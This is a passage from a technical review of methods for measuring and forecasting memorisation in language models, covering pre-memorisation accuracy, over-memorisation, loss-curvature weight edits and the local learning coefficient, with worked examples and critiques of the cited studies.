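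At every checkpoint, they sample several answers to each training question and record the share that end in the right number. They also compute the *perplexity* of the reference solution, which is the exponential of its average loss per token. A perplexity of 1 means that the model is certain of every token, and a perplexity of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of one half. If the perplexity is at or below a threshold p, the question counts as memorised, and the model gets no credit for it at that checkpoint. (One sentence in the paper has this inequality the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.) In symbols,

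masked accuracy = accuracy if perplexity > p, and 0 otherwise;

pre-memorisation accuracy at epoch m = the smaller of (highest masked accuracy up to epoch m) and (accuracy at epoch m).

Taking the smaller value corrects for questions the model used to solve but no longer does. The average over all training questions is the predicted test accuracy.

This invented example has three questions and p = 1.5. Each cell gives the accuracy, with the perplexity of the reference solution in brackets.

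| Question | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Pre-memorisation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% (2.5) | 80% (1.9) | 100% (1.1) | 80% |
| B | 0% (3.0) | 10% (2.0) | 100% (1.1) | 10% |
| C | 50% (2.4) | 90% (2.0) | 70% (1.7) | 70% |

By epoch 3, the model answers A and B perfectly, but it could solve only A before memorising the solution. It never memorises the solution to C, and the method uses its lower accuracy on C at epoch 3 instead of the earlier 90%. Ordinary training accuracy is 90%, while pre-memorisation accuracy averages 53%, so the method predicts that the model will answer about 53% of new questions correctly.

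Kang and colleagues compared predictions of this kind with real test scores for Llama3 8B and Gemma2 9B on GSM8K and MATH, varying the learning rate, the number of epochs and the amount of data. The predictions were close to the real scores. For Llama, the measure accounted for 94% of the variation in test accuracy on GSM8K and 95% on MATH. For Gemma, it accounted for 97% and 88%. For Llama on GSM8K, the measure had a correlation of 0.98 with the gap between training and test accuracy. Three older measures, based on the variance of the gradients, the distance the weights had moved and the model's confidence, had correlations between −0.72 and 0.59.

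The researchers set the threshold by trying a range of values and keeping the one that best predicted test accuracy. The method therefore needs some test scores, and part of the close fit comes from choosing the threshold this way. However, one to three runs were enough to find a threshold that worked on further runs with the same model and dataset, if those first runs differed in test accuracy and included some memorisation. A threshold calibrated on half of the test questions also worked on the other half.

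The method probably works because a training question is still fairly new to a model until the model has fitted its solution. Before that point, the model's accuracy on the question should be close to its accuracy on a test question, so the method in effect recovers a held-out score from the training set.

This also means that the method can't detect grokking. Once a question's perplexity has fallen below the threshold for good, every later masked accuracy is zero, so its pre-memorisation accuracy can't rise above the best masked accuracy it had already reached. If a model memorised all the solutions before finding the rule, the predicted test score would stay low while the actual score climbed. The close fit on GSM8K and MATH suggests that little of this happened in these runs, which lasted at most 12 epochs.

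The measure also identifies individual questions that a model has learned badly. Kang and colleagues made the model begin its answers with "First" or "We know that", which forces it away from the stored wording. Accuracy on the training questions, which had been almost perfect, fell much more for questions with low pre-memorisation accuracy than for those with high pre-memorisation accuracy. The researchers then used GPT to write new versions of the questions that scored below 75% on the measure. On GSM8K, adding these to the training set matched the test accuracy of randomly chosen additions while using half as much data, and on the easier levels of MATH the gain was about 1.5 times. This result is useful evidence because nobody tuned the threshold to produce it. A later paper, *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, uses the altered openings but does not retest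 the measure.

### Good answers, narrow solutions

A model can keep its test accuracy and still lose the ability to solve a problem in more than one way. In over-memorisation, test accuracy stays good while the perplexity of the test's reference solutions rises, which means the model now assigns a very low probability to these valid solutions.

The training loss causes this. Each update makes the reference token more probable and all the alternatives less probable, including those that are just as good. Suppose a solution could open with "In May" or "Natalia sold", and the training text uses the second. Ten epochs of updates push the probability of the first towards zero. The model still reaches the right answer because it needs only one valid way to solve the problem.

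To measure the harm this does, the researchers compared two checkpoints of Llama-3.1-8B from a run on 100,000 maths examples. Perplexity on the GSM8K reference solutions was about 4.5 times as high at the later checkpoint.

| Measure | After epoch 3 | After epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| Average accuracy on GSM8K with four altered openings | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Average accuracy on six less similar tests | 60.2% | 58.1% |
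| Calibration error (gap between confidence and accuracy) | 0.145 | 0.204 |
| Variety of wording across answers | 47.7 | 37.7 |
| Success at telling training examples from new ones by their loss (50 is chance) | 58.5 | 72.2 |

The losses in accuracy are small. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a single score near 75% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. One set of science questions accounts for about half of the fall across the six less similar tests, and the later checkpoint did better on another of the six. Confidence, variety and privacy changed more than accuracy.

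The loss of variety matters when a developer samples several answers and keeps the best one. With three or more samples per question, the earlier checkpoint did better, although its single answers were slightly worse. This seems to be due to more than overconfidence, which makes a model keep giving the same answer. The researchers raised the sampling temperature to as high as 2.0, making improbable tokens more likely, and the later checkpoint still lagged behind. Its alternative answers therefore seem to have become worse as well as rarer.

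They also report the pattern on code and science. On HumanEval, a programming test, perplexity rose from 1.8 after epoch 2 to 4.1 after epoch 10, while accuracy rose slightly, from 47% to 51%. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, perplexity rose from 4.5 to 40.5 over the same period, while accuracy went from 22% to 25%. The GPQA result is weaker evidence because each question has four options, so guessing also scores 25%.

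All this shows up in the perplexity of held-out reference solutions, but not in validation accuracy alone. A developer could choose quite different checkpoints depending on which measure they use. In a run with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, validation accuracy was highest at epoch 9 and validation perplexity was lowest at epoch 2. The epoch 2 checkpoint scored 70.6% on the less similar tests, against 67.9% for the epoch 9 checkpoint, and was only 1.3 points worse on the familiar tests. With a related method called PiSSA, however, the low-perplexity checkpoint did no better on the less similar tests and was three points worse on the familiar ones.

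*Unveiling Over-Memorization* therefore recommends choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy among those whose perplexity is within some limit, or training for one to four epochs. Another option is to average the weights from epochs 3 and 10. The merged model scored 78.5% on GSM8K and 61.4% on the less similar tests, better than either checkpoint alone.

### More than the context allows

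Most pretraining text has no final answer to mark, so a measure for pretraining has to work from the loss. The difficulty is that a passage can have a low loss because it is easy to predict. Contextual memorisation, the measure that Ghosh and colleagues proposed, deals with this by asking whether the model predicts a string better than it ever could have from the rest of its training data. The score at epoch e is

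(L* − L) ÷ L*, or 0 if L is not below L*,

where L is the loss on the string at epoch e, and L* is the lowest loss that a model reaches on it, at any epoch, when it trains on the same data without that string.

Suppose that at epoch 5 the loss on a string is 1.3 for a model that trains on it and 1.6 for a model that trains only on the other strings. The second model's loss later reaches a minimum of 1.2. Counterfactual memorisation compares the two models at the same epoch, so it already counts the string as memorised at epoch 5. The contextual measure doesn't, because training on the other strings alone eventually brings the loss below 1.3. If the first model's loss falls to 0.3, the contextual score is (1.2 − 0.3) ÷ 1.2 = 0.75. The numbers from 1 to 1,000 should score close to zero throughout training.

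The main experiments differ quite a bit from pretraining on web text. Ghosh and colleagues trained existing language models, with up to 13 billion parameters, for many epochs on strings from artificial languages whose predictability they could control exactly. The strings of a highly varied language all began to count as memorised within a narrow range of epochs, while those of a more repetitive language did so at widely spread epochs. At the epoch when the models best predicted unseen strings, they had memorised nearly all of the varied language's training strings and a good part of the repetitive one's, by both the contextual and the counterfactual measures.

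A fixed loss threshold gave nearly the opposite result. With the threshold at 0.2, none of the varied language counted as memorised at that epoch, and almost all of the repetitive one did. When the researchers enlarged the training set of the repetitive language from 16 to 1,024 strings, the models learned the language better and more strings fell below the fixed threshold. But the contextual score fell, because the models had also become better at predicting strings they had not trained on. A developer who watched only the fixed threshold would have mistaken better learning of the language for memorising. Ghosh and colleagues found that the measures also give different starting points for memorisation in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Bengali.

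In principle, L* requires a separate training run for every string. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this by substituting a held-out string of the same frequency, because strings of equal frequency had similar losses in their artificial languages. With web text, nobody knows a passage's true probability, so a good substitute is harder to find.

Using stand-ins, a developer could compute a provisional score during a run from the lowest held-out loss so far. But that minimum might still fall, and in grokking it would fall a long way. The addition network's loss on unseen sums ended very low. If that value were used as L*, the measure could date the start of memorisation far too late, even though the network had been answering from memory for thousands of epochs. The score is therefore most informative when the held-out loss has already passed its minimum and will not fall again, but during a plateau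 a developer doesn't know whether that is the case.

### Forecasting which passages a model will recite

Sometimes a developer cares more about one passage, such as a customer's address, than about the average. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tried to forecast which passages a large model would recite by first testing models that took less compute to train. They used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text in the same order. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given the passage's first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly.

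The forecast is that the final model will recite the same passages as a model trained with less compute. *Precision* is the share of forecast passages that the final model does recite, and *recall* is the share of passages recited by the final model that the forecast included. The table shows forecasts for the model with 12 billion parameters. The shares of compute are estimates based on model size and training length.

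| Source of the forecast | Share of the final model's computing cost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model, 70 million parameters | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| Finished model, 1 billion parameters | 8% | 0.931 | 0.512 |
| The large model's own early checkpoint | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| The large model's own middle checkpoint | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| Finished model, 6.9 billion parameters | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
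| The large model's own late checkpoint | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

If a cheap model recites a passage, the large one very probably will too, but a cheap model's failure to recite it is only weak evidence that the large one won't. The early checkpoint failed to recite half of the passages that the finished model recited, even though the comparison included only passages the checkpoint had already trained on. Further copies of those passages later in the data might explain some of the failures. For someone who needs to know that a private record is safe, the forecast is weak until most of the training budget has been spent.

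In an earlier draft, an error in the analysis code made the checkpoints' recall look much higher than it was. The 2026 position paper, which has the same first author, still states that checkpoints predict memorisation better than smaller, fully trained models do. The corrected figures suggest the opposite. The smaller model had higher recall with 58% of the compute, and the model with 1 billion parameters slightly outperformed a checkpoint that used twice as much compute. The two sets of rows cover different amounts of text, so small differences mean little. But Biderman and colleagues' 2023 compute analysis also found that, above roughly 10% of the final compute budget, the smallest model that could use the available compute gave the best forecast.

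A better forecast would have to account for repetition and timing. In their review of this work, Biderman and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues (2024) found that verbatim memorisation requires considerable repetition. Many passages that a model seems to have memorised after seeing them once follow a template or a common pattern.

Studies have found that models are more likely to memorise data that appears late in training. Models also seem to absorb new sequences most readily about 10–20% of the way through training, and to lose early material unless it recurs. Earlier experiments had suggested that a passage's position in the training data made no difference, so the 2023 paper proposed that developers could put sensitive passages first and test an early checkpoint. The later findings make the results of such a test hard to interpret, whether or not it detects memorisation. The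 position paper lists the basic forecasting problem as open, and no theory yet combines a model's free capacity, its command of language and the competition from other data.

The predictability of the text may also matter, but the evidence is confusing. In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied about 10,000 passages with the Pythia models and counted a passage as memorised if the model reproduced more than half of its pairs of neighbouring tokens. When they inserted, deleted, replaced or shuffled tokens in the prompts, the scores of memorised passages fell by 0.6 and those of the others by only 0.01. Much of this difference is unavoidable, because scores already near zero can hardly fall.

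About 79% of the memorised passages had low redundancy, meaning that their tokens were hard to predict from one another. Yet the conclusion in the abstract is that *more* redundant content is easier to memorise. The printed formula for redundancy lacks a minus sign, so it would give less predictable text a higher score. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the study is better evidence that recitation depends on the exact prompt than that redundancy makes memorising easier or harder.

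### Changing the problem at each checkpoint

A developer can also test directly whether a model has stored answers by altering the training problems and asking it again. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, ran this test throughout fine-tuning on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says, "Ben is a knave," and Ben says, "We are both knights." Ann must be the knight and Ben the knave. If Ben instead says, "Exactly one of us is a knight," then Ann must be the knave and Ben the knight. A program can make these changes, keep the difficulty about the same and compute the new answer.

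Their memorisation score is the share of all puzzles that a model solves in the original form but not after the change:

score = (number solved − number still solved after the change) ÷ total number.

The *inconsistency ratio* divides the same difference by the number of puzzles solved instead. The score and the ratio can move in opposite directions. For example, if a model at an early checkpoint solves 400 of 1,000 training puzzles and still solves 120 of those after the change, the score is 0.28 and the inconsistency ratio is 70%. If it later solves all 1,000 and still solves 500 after the change, the score rises to 0.50 but the ratio drops to 50%.

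A model with a high memorisation score may still be learning the rule. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B for 50 epochs, it memorised more and more puzzles, but its accuracy on new puzzles also rose. Of the puzzles it answered correctly, it could still solve a growing share after they were changed. GPT-4o-mini, which they trained for five epochs, showed a similar pattern. Training on puzzles with one number of people generally helped with other numbers too, which stored answers could not explain. After GPT-4o-mini had trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, with answers but no worked steps, it solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none.

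Changing the names or the order of statements in a puzzle lowered accuracy less than changing its logic. When the rules were switched so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, accuracy fell almost to zero, and the memorisation score of Llama3-8B reached about 80%. That score probably reflects a fixed idea of what a knight is more than stored answers to particular puzzles, so anyone who tested only this version would greatly overestimate memorisation.

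An altered puzzle is a new puzzle, so a model that solves half of all new puzzles should solve roughly half of the altered ones, whether or not it memorised the originals. The useful comparison is between altered training puzzles and entirely new ones of the same kind. If the model does worse on the altered ones, the memorised answers are interfering.

### What could warn a developer in time

Methods that use signals from inside the model, such as the routing measures in OLMoE or loss curvature, have different requirements from methods that use losses and answers.

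| Method | Training data | Saved checkpoints | Held-out or test data | Warning during a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-memorisation accuracy | Questions with reference solutions | Results from every checkpoint so far | Test scores from one to three earlier runs | Yes, in fine-tuning |
| Validation accuracy with perplexity | Not needed | Only to return to an earlier one | Questions with reference solutions | Yes |
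| Contextual memorisation | The strings to check | Losses from every epoch so far | Comparison runs or matched held-out strings | Provisional |
| Forecasting recitation | The passages to check | An early one, or a smaller finished model | Not needed | Yes, for passages the model already recites |
| Altered problems | Problems that a program can change and solve | Only to follow the trend | Fresh problems, for comparison | Yes |

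Of these methods, tracking validation accuracy together with perplexity takes the fewest resources, and it doesn't require access to the training data. Where a program can generate altered problems, they add the most, because they also reveal leaked answers.

All five signals can show that a model is currently relying on stored material. None of the studies followed a model from a long plateau into a late jump, so there is no evidence that these signals can distinguish a model that will generalise later from one that never will. The addition network gives a reason to doubt that they can. An altered sum is just another unseen sum, so scores on altered sums would have stayed flat while the rule was forming. Excluded loss did change during that time, but nobody could have computed it before training ended.

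## Can a model's internals show that it is memorising?

Restricted and excluded loss require a description of the finished circuit. Nobody has such a description for a whole language model, so a usable signal has to be computed from the weights or activity without one. How useful a signal is to a developer depends on whether researchers have checked it against text the model had certainly memorised, whether they tracked it during training or only measured finished models, whether it gives a warning before the model's answers change, and how much computation it needs on a large model.

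### Curvature with two weights

Loss curvature describes how steeply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Imagine a trained model with only two weights. Moving the first by x and the second by y raises its loss on one training example by

½ × (10x² + 100y²).

The curvature is 10 in the first direction and 100 in the second. Moving the first weight by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the loss, and moving the second by 0.1 adds 0.5.

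Suppose this example is a phone number. The first weight belongs to a general mechanism that all 1,000 training examples use, and the second is used only to recall the number. For the other 999 examples, the curvature is still 10 in the first direction but 0 in the second. Averaged over all 1,000, the curvature is 10 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second.

The second direction is sharp for the phone number alone but almost flat on average across examples. Earlier studies also found that single memorised examples have sharp directions, because a small change to the weights can destroy an exact memory. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) built a method on this contrast between single examples and the average. They write that the sharp directions of single examples largely cancel out in the average. "Diluted"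 would be more accurate, because the method averages squared quantities, which can't cancel.

### Approximating curvature with K-FAC

Describing curvature in full requires a table with one number for every pair of weights. A single weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs has 44 million weights, and so about 2 × 10¹⁵ pairs. Merullo and colleagues used an established approximation called K-FAC, which replaces this table with two much smaller ones.

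During training, the gradient for the weight between input j and output i is the activity arriving at input j multiplied by the error signal coming back to output i. K-FAC averages the activities and error signals separately, in two tables. Table A records how the inputs vary together, and table G does the same for the error signals. For the matrix above, A has 16 million entries and G has 121 million. The researchers filled in the tables by running about 20 million tokens through the model.

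Each table has its own set of characteristic directions (eigenvectors), each with a strength (eigenvalue). Pairing a direction from G with one from A gives a component of the weight matrix, and

curvature of component (i, j) ≈ strength of direction i in G × strength of direction j in A.

The weight edit ranks the components by this product, keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and deletes the rest. For example, if the strengths are 4 and 1 in G and 3 and 1 in A, the products are 12, 4, 3 and 1, for a total of 20. If the chosen share is 60%, the edit keeps only the first component.

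Before editing anything, Merullo and colleagues checked whether memorised text activates the flat directions more strongly than other text does. They collected passages that OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public pretraining data, could continue word for word for 48 tokens. At layer 22, these passages activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than other text did, while the other text activated the most curved tenth 26% more strongly than the memorised passages did.

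### What the edit removed

The researchers then edited two weight matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping 60% of the curvature. They compared this with BalancedSubnet, a method that learns from labelled examples which weights to switch off. All figures below are percentages.

| Test | Original model | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from the training data recited exactly | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
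| Historical quotations recited exactly | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Trivia questions from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia questions with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Science questions with the key fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| Logical expressions with "and", "or" and "not" | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
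| Ordering seven objects from clues | 32.8 | 30.4 | 36.0 |

The quotations are the best test of recitation because neither method was tuned on them. BalancedSubnet mostly removed recitation of text like its own training examples, while the curvature edit also removed most recitation of the quotations. However, choosing which layers to edit required labelled memorised passages. The edit also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8, which means the typical probability of the true token fell from 5.3% to 4.4%.

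A simpler edit did nearly as well without measuring curvature. It uses the singular value decomposition to split a matrix into directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix amplifies them, and deletes the weakest. This left OLMo-2 7B reciting 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations, with slightly lower perplexity than the curvature edit. In the 1-billion-parameter version, the curvature edit did better on the quotations, leaving 27.7% recited against 39.6% for the simpler edit. Flat directions are therefore linked to recitation, but a developer may not need to measure curvature to reduce it.

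Merullo and colleagues don't claim that the memorised text is gone. When they changed the position of the prompts, the average length of exactly recited text rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They also expect that further training could bring back some of the recitation.

For the cleanest check on known memorisation, the researchers trained an image model with random labels on 10% of its pictures. It could learn these labels only by memorising them, as in the experiments by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues. After the edit, the share of these pictures for which the model gave the random label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share for which it gave the true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

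### Why arithmetic suffers too

In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original model and the edited model wrote identical reasoning, ending in 20 + 80 + 160, but the original gave the right total, 260, and the edited model gave 220.

General damage can't explain such errors, because BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more but lowered GSM8K scores far less. The edit seems to have damaged calculation in particular. Scores also fell sharply on two tasks from a collection of reasoning problems, from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects and from 70.8% to 62.4% on following directions to see whether they lead back to the start. Both tasks involve keeping a running total. Scores on the tests of pure logic hardly changed, and the gain on logical expressions was 12 questions out of 250, which could be chance.

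Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model memorised its sums or calculates them by a precise method that relies on narrowly used directions. Memorising is feasible for the two-digit problems in one of their tests, since there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers.

Average curvature can't distinguish a general rule from a stored answer. If the second weight in the two-weight model carried out a general rule for addition that only one of the 1,000 examples needed, the average curvature in that direction would still be 0.1, as it was for the phone number. A flat direction is therefore one that few examples in the sample use, whether for a rule or for a stored answer.

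The results for facts fit this reading. The edit barely changed the model's accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on the rarest kinds, such as a company's chief executive, fell by as much as 78%. A model has to memorise both kinds, so the difference seems to come from how often they occur. (The researchers took the frequency ranking from an older model and treat it as only a rough guide.) One could test this reading by measuring curvature on text full of sums. If the edit then no longer harmed arithmetic, including sums too long to have been memorised, the losses in the original experiment would be weak evidence about memorisation.

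### The local learning coefficient

Curvature describes the loss very close to one setting of the weights. The local learning coefficient (LLC), from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, describes how much of the space around that setting has almost the same low loss. Here are three possible shapes of the loss around a solution, where x and y are again the distances moved by two weights and y stays between −1 and 1.

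| Extra loss | Area where the extra loss is at most ε | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | πε | 1 |
| x² (y has no effect) | 4√ε | ½ |
| x⁴ (y has no effect) | 4 × ε to the power ¼ | ¼ |

The LLC is the exponent of ε in each area. If the tolerance ε becomes 100 times smaller, the first area shrinks 100-fold, the second 10-fold and the third only about threefold. A low LLC means that many changes to the weights do almost no harm, so the solution can be described roughly, in few bits. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason to expect a difference between memorising and generalising, since a network that memorises its training data uses a large share of its weights, while one with a general solution needs fewer. Curvature alone misses part of this, because in the third row it is zero in every direction even though moving x eventually raises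 the loss.

The theory ranks solutions by a total cost,

n × loss + LLC × log n,

where n is the number of training examples and a lower cost is better. When two solutions fit the data equally well, the one with the lower LLC wins. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, apply this to small networks whose LLC they can calculate exactly. They describe grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a higher LLC to a generalising one with a lower LLC. In their account, the LLC determines which solution is preferable, but the training method governs when the network gets there. That makes it a poor basis for forecasting the jump.

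In language modelling, more complex solutions usually fit better, so lowering one term usually raises the other. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.30 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.28 and an LLC of 40. The second becomes preferable once 0.02n exceeds 30 log n, at about 14,400 examples. With plenty of data, then, the LLC of a model that is learning properly should grow. Strictly, the formula applies to Bayesian inference, and the evidence connecting it to ordinary training is experimental.

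### What the coefficient has shown in language models

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed the local learning coefficient (LLC) through the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into five stages at the points where the LLC briefly levelled off. Most stages matched changes in what the model could do. The model first learned which token tends to follow which, then common longer phrases, and then formed the induction heads that copy from earlier text. The divisions were similar in runs with other seeds. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) adds that the LLC usually rises during such stages.

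Common phrases are closer to memorised material, while copying is a general rule. A developer who saw only the curve could tell when something changed, but would need other tests to find out which kind of learning was happening.

Urdshals and colleagues extended the measurements to Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To measure compressibility, they rounded every weight to one of a limited number of values and found the fewest values that kept the extra loss below 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher LLC needed more values, and a straight line accounted for at least 98% of the variation over chosen stretches of training.

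The close fit may reflect only a shared trend, as with the routing measures in OLMoE, because in most of the models both the LLC and the number of values needed rose as training went on. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting compressibility against training steps gives similar curves. They also did not compare the LLC with passages that the models had memorised, although Pythia would suit such a test because its training data is public. The LLC thus measures something like complexity in real language models, but its link to memorisation there is still inferred from theory.

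### How reliable are the estimates?

Nobody can calculate the LLC of a language model exactly. The usual estimator, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, sends the weights on a random walk that keeps them near their trained values and records how much the loss rises:

estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start),

where nβ is a setting that the researcher chooses. The estimates were very similar for ten training runs of a language model with 3.4 million parameters. Consistency doesn't make them correct, however.

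*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) tested five versions of the walk on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters. These networks only multiply matrices together, and their true LLC is known mathematically. Every version could get the average right with a suitable step size, but the standard version broke down numerically in many runs at those step sizes. Versions that adapt the step to each weight were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked networks in the right order more often, which is what matters for comparing checkpoints. The size and direction of the errors also depended on the shape of the loss around the solution. That shape changes during training, so part of a trend in the estimated LLC might come from the estimator's errors.

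Hitchcock and Hoogland could check only whether the estimates for a small language model were consistent, because the true value is unknown. When the step size was too large, the best adaptive version failed obviously, while the standard one could return plausible but wrong numbers.

The problems are worse in larger models. Urdshals and colleagues call their values unrealistic, because the estimates are only in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters. They set nβ to 30, so by the formula an estimate of 100 means that the loss rose by an average of 3.3 during the walk. That rise is larger than the total loss of a good language model on ordinary text, so the estimate hardly describes the close neighbourhood of a solution. They therefore compare only checkpoints of the same model under the same settings, assuming that the errors are similar across checkpoints.

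One estimate for the 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end graphics processor, so 100 checkpoints would take 350 hours, which is feasible for a large developer. If the time grows in proportion to model size, a model 100 times larger would need about 350 hours for a single estimate. Small models take much less time. Tracking a whole training run took roughly one hour on one of Google's AI chips for the regression networks in Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues' *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025). *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) calls the measurement "extremely non-trivial" even in small grokking networks.

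### Simpler signals

The overall size of the weights, or *weight norm*, takes almost no compute to measure. In the addition network, it fell while accuracy on unseen sums was still flat, so it was an early sign of generalisation. It is much harder to interpret in a language model because it also depends on the learning rate, the weight decay and the normalisation layers, which can cancel out a rescaling of the weights before them. An experiment by Urdshals and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. When they added random noise in proportion to each weight, Pythia checkpoints with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less of it, as expected. With noise of a fixed size, the pattern was less clear, probably because the weights had changed in size during pretraining.

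*Effective rank* is the number of independent directions that a weight matrix uses. Yunis and colleagues found that it falls as weight decay gets stronger, and linked this fall to generalisation. Merullo and colleagues trained image models with ten per cent random labels and weight decay between 0.05 and 0.6. Stronger weight decay separated memorised from ordinary pictures more clearly, but the separation was much sharper in directions found by curvature than in those found by singular values. The singular-value edit of OLMo-2 is better evidence that rank is related to memorisation outside toy tasks, because deleting weak directions stopped most of the recitation.

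Urdshals and colleagues also compressed Pythia by reducing its weight matrices to fewer directions. The models could generally be compressed less this way as training went on, although the trend levelled off in the largest one. A network that groks is supposed to become simpler when it generalises, but a language model in pretraining becomes more complex as it keeps adding rules and facts. A developer who treated rising complexity as a sign of memorising would therefore see that sign throughout a normal training run.

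Early oscillations in the loss are the easiest signal to collect, since training records the loss anyway. Notsawo and colleagues proposed them as a sign that a small network will later grok. In pretraining, however, the average loss would hide an oscillation tied to one skill, just as it hides small sudden gains.

A more promising signal from small networks is the *local dimension* of a model's activity, roughly the number of independent directions in which similar activity patterns differ. *Less is More* (2025) measured it on the training data of networks learning modular addition. The dimension rose over the first few thousand steps in all runs, then dropped markedly in those that grokked. Unlike most of the other studies, this one included runs that never generalised and used a measure that needs no held-out data. The drop indicates that a network is generalising, but that doesn't mean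 it can predict when generalisation will start. Modular addition also has only one rule to find, whereas a language model learns many skills, so a drop there would be harder to attribute to any one of them.

### Guessing and recalling

A researcher can examine how a model processes a particular passage instead of looking for one number for the whole model. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) did this for 64-token passages from the training data of three Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. They counted a passage as memorised if the model reproduced the second half exactly when given the first half.

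For each passage, the researchers recorded how strongly every token attended to every earlier one. This gives a triangular picture for each layer, in which a repeated phrase shows up as a diagonal line. They trained small image-recognition networks to sort the passages into categories using these pictures. If the networks kept confusing two categories, the language model probably processed both the same way.

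An earlier scheme by Prashanth and colleagues has four categories: text that is not memorised, text with many copies in the training data, text that follows a template, and text supposedly memorised from only a few copies. The classifiers reached an F1 score of 64.7% in its worst category. F1 combines how much of a category a classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns text to that category. Dentan and colleagues tried 54 schemes, and with the best one the classifiers reached 89.0% in the worst category. That scheme has three categories: not memorised, *guessed*, where much of the second half can be inferred from the first, and *recalled*, which covers all other memorised text.

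Splitting the recalled passages by their number of copies made the classifiers worse. Dentan and colleagues conclude that memorising from a few copies is not a separate mechanism, and that many supposed cases are guesses. The difference between memorising and guessing matters for other studies too. Merullo and colleagues, for example, counted as memorised a list of codes that runs 117, 127, 137, 147. After they edited the model, it still continued the list with 157, 167 and 177 before straying from the original, presumably because it could follow the pattern without a stored copy.

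However, the classifier adds little as a detector, because anyone who has the training passage can check directly whether the model recites it, and can identify a guess by comparing the passage's two halves. The classifier is more useful as evidence that guessing and recalling look different inside the model. Guessing mainly involved the lower layers, while recall relied on links between neighbouring tokens in the upper layers.

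The classifiers may partly be recognising kinds of text rather than memorisation, because repetitive text produces diagonal lines in many models, including ones that never trained on it. The 2026 position paper by Biderman and colleagues supports this concern, reporting that some popular interpretation methods yield plausible results even on untrained networks. Running the same passages through a model trained on other data would provide a control, showing how much of the pattern depends on memorisation.

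### The four questions applied

| Signal | Checked against known memorisation | Followed over training | Advance warning | Cost on a large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature (K-FAC) | Yes, recited text and random labels | No | Untested | Moderate: about 20 million tokens, plus labelled passages to choose layers |
| Local learning coefficient | Not in language models | Yes, up to 6.9 billion parameters | None shown for memorisation | High: 3.5 hours per estimate at that size |
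| Weight norm | Only in small networks | Yes, in small networks | Yes, in the addition network | Negligible |
| Effective rank and singular values | Yes, through the edit of OLMo-2 | Indirectly, through compression of Pythia | None shown | Low |
| Early oscillations | Only through grokking in small networks | Yes, in small networks | Claimed for small networks | Negligible |
| Local dimension | Only through grokking in small networks | Yes, in small networks | Unclear | Low: activity on a few thousand tokens |
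| Attention classifier | Yes, recited text | No | No | Low, once researchers have labelled several thousand passages |

The methods with the best evidence on memorised text come from studies of finished models, and nobody has compared the measure with the best record over training against such text. An experiment could close this gap with modest resources. Researchers could insert random passages into the training data of an open model at known steps, then measure curvature at each checkpoint to see whether the model begins to rely on flat directions for those passages before it can recite them. They would have to find those directions again at each checkpoint. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that the individual neurons involved in a model's broad mechanisms keep changing during training, even though the mechanisms stay the same.

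## Does reverse engineering of toy networks carry over to frontier models?

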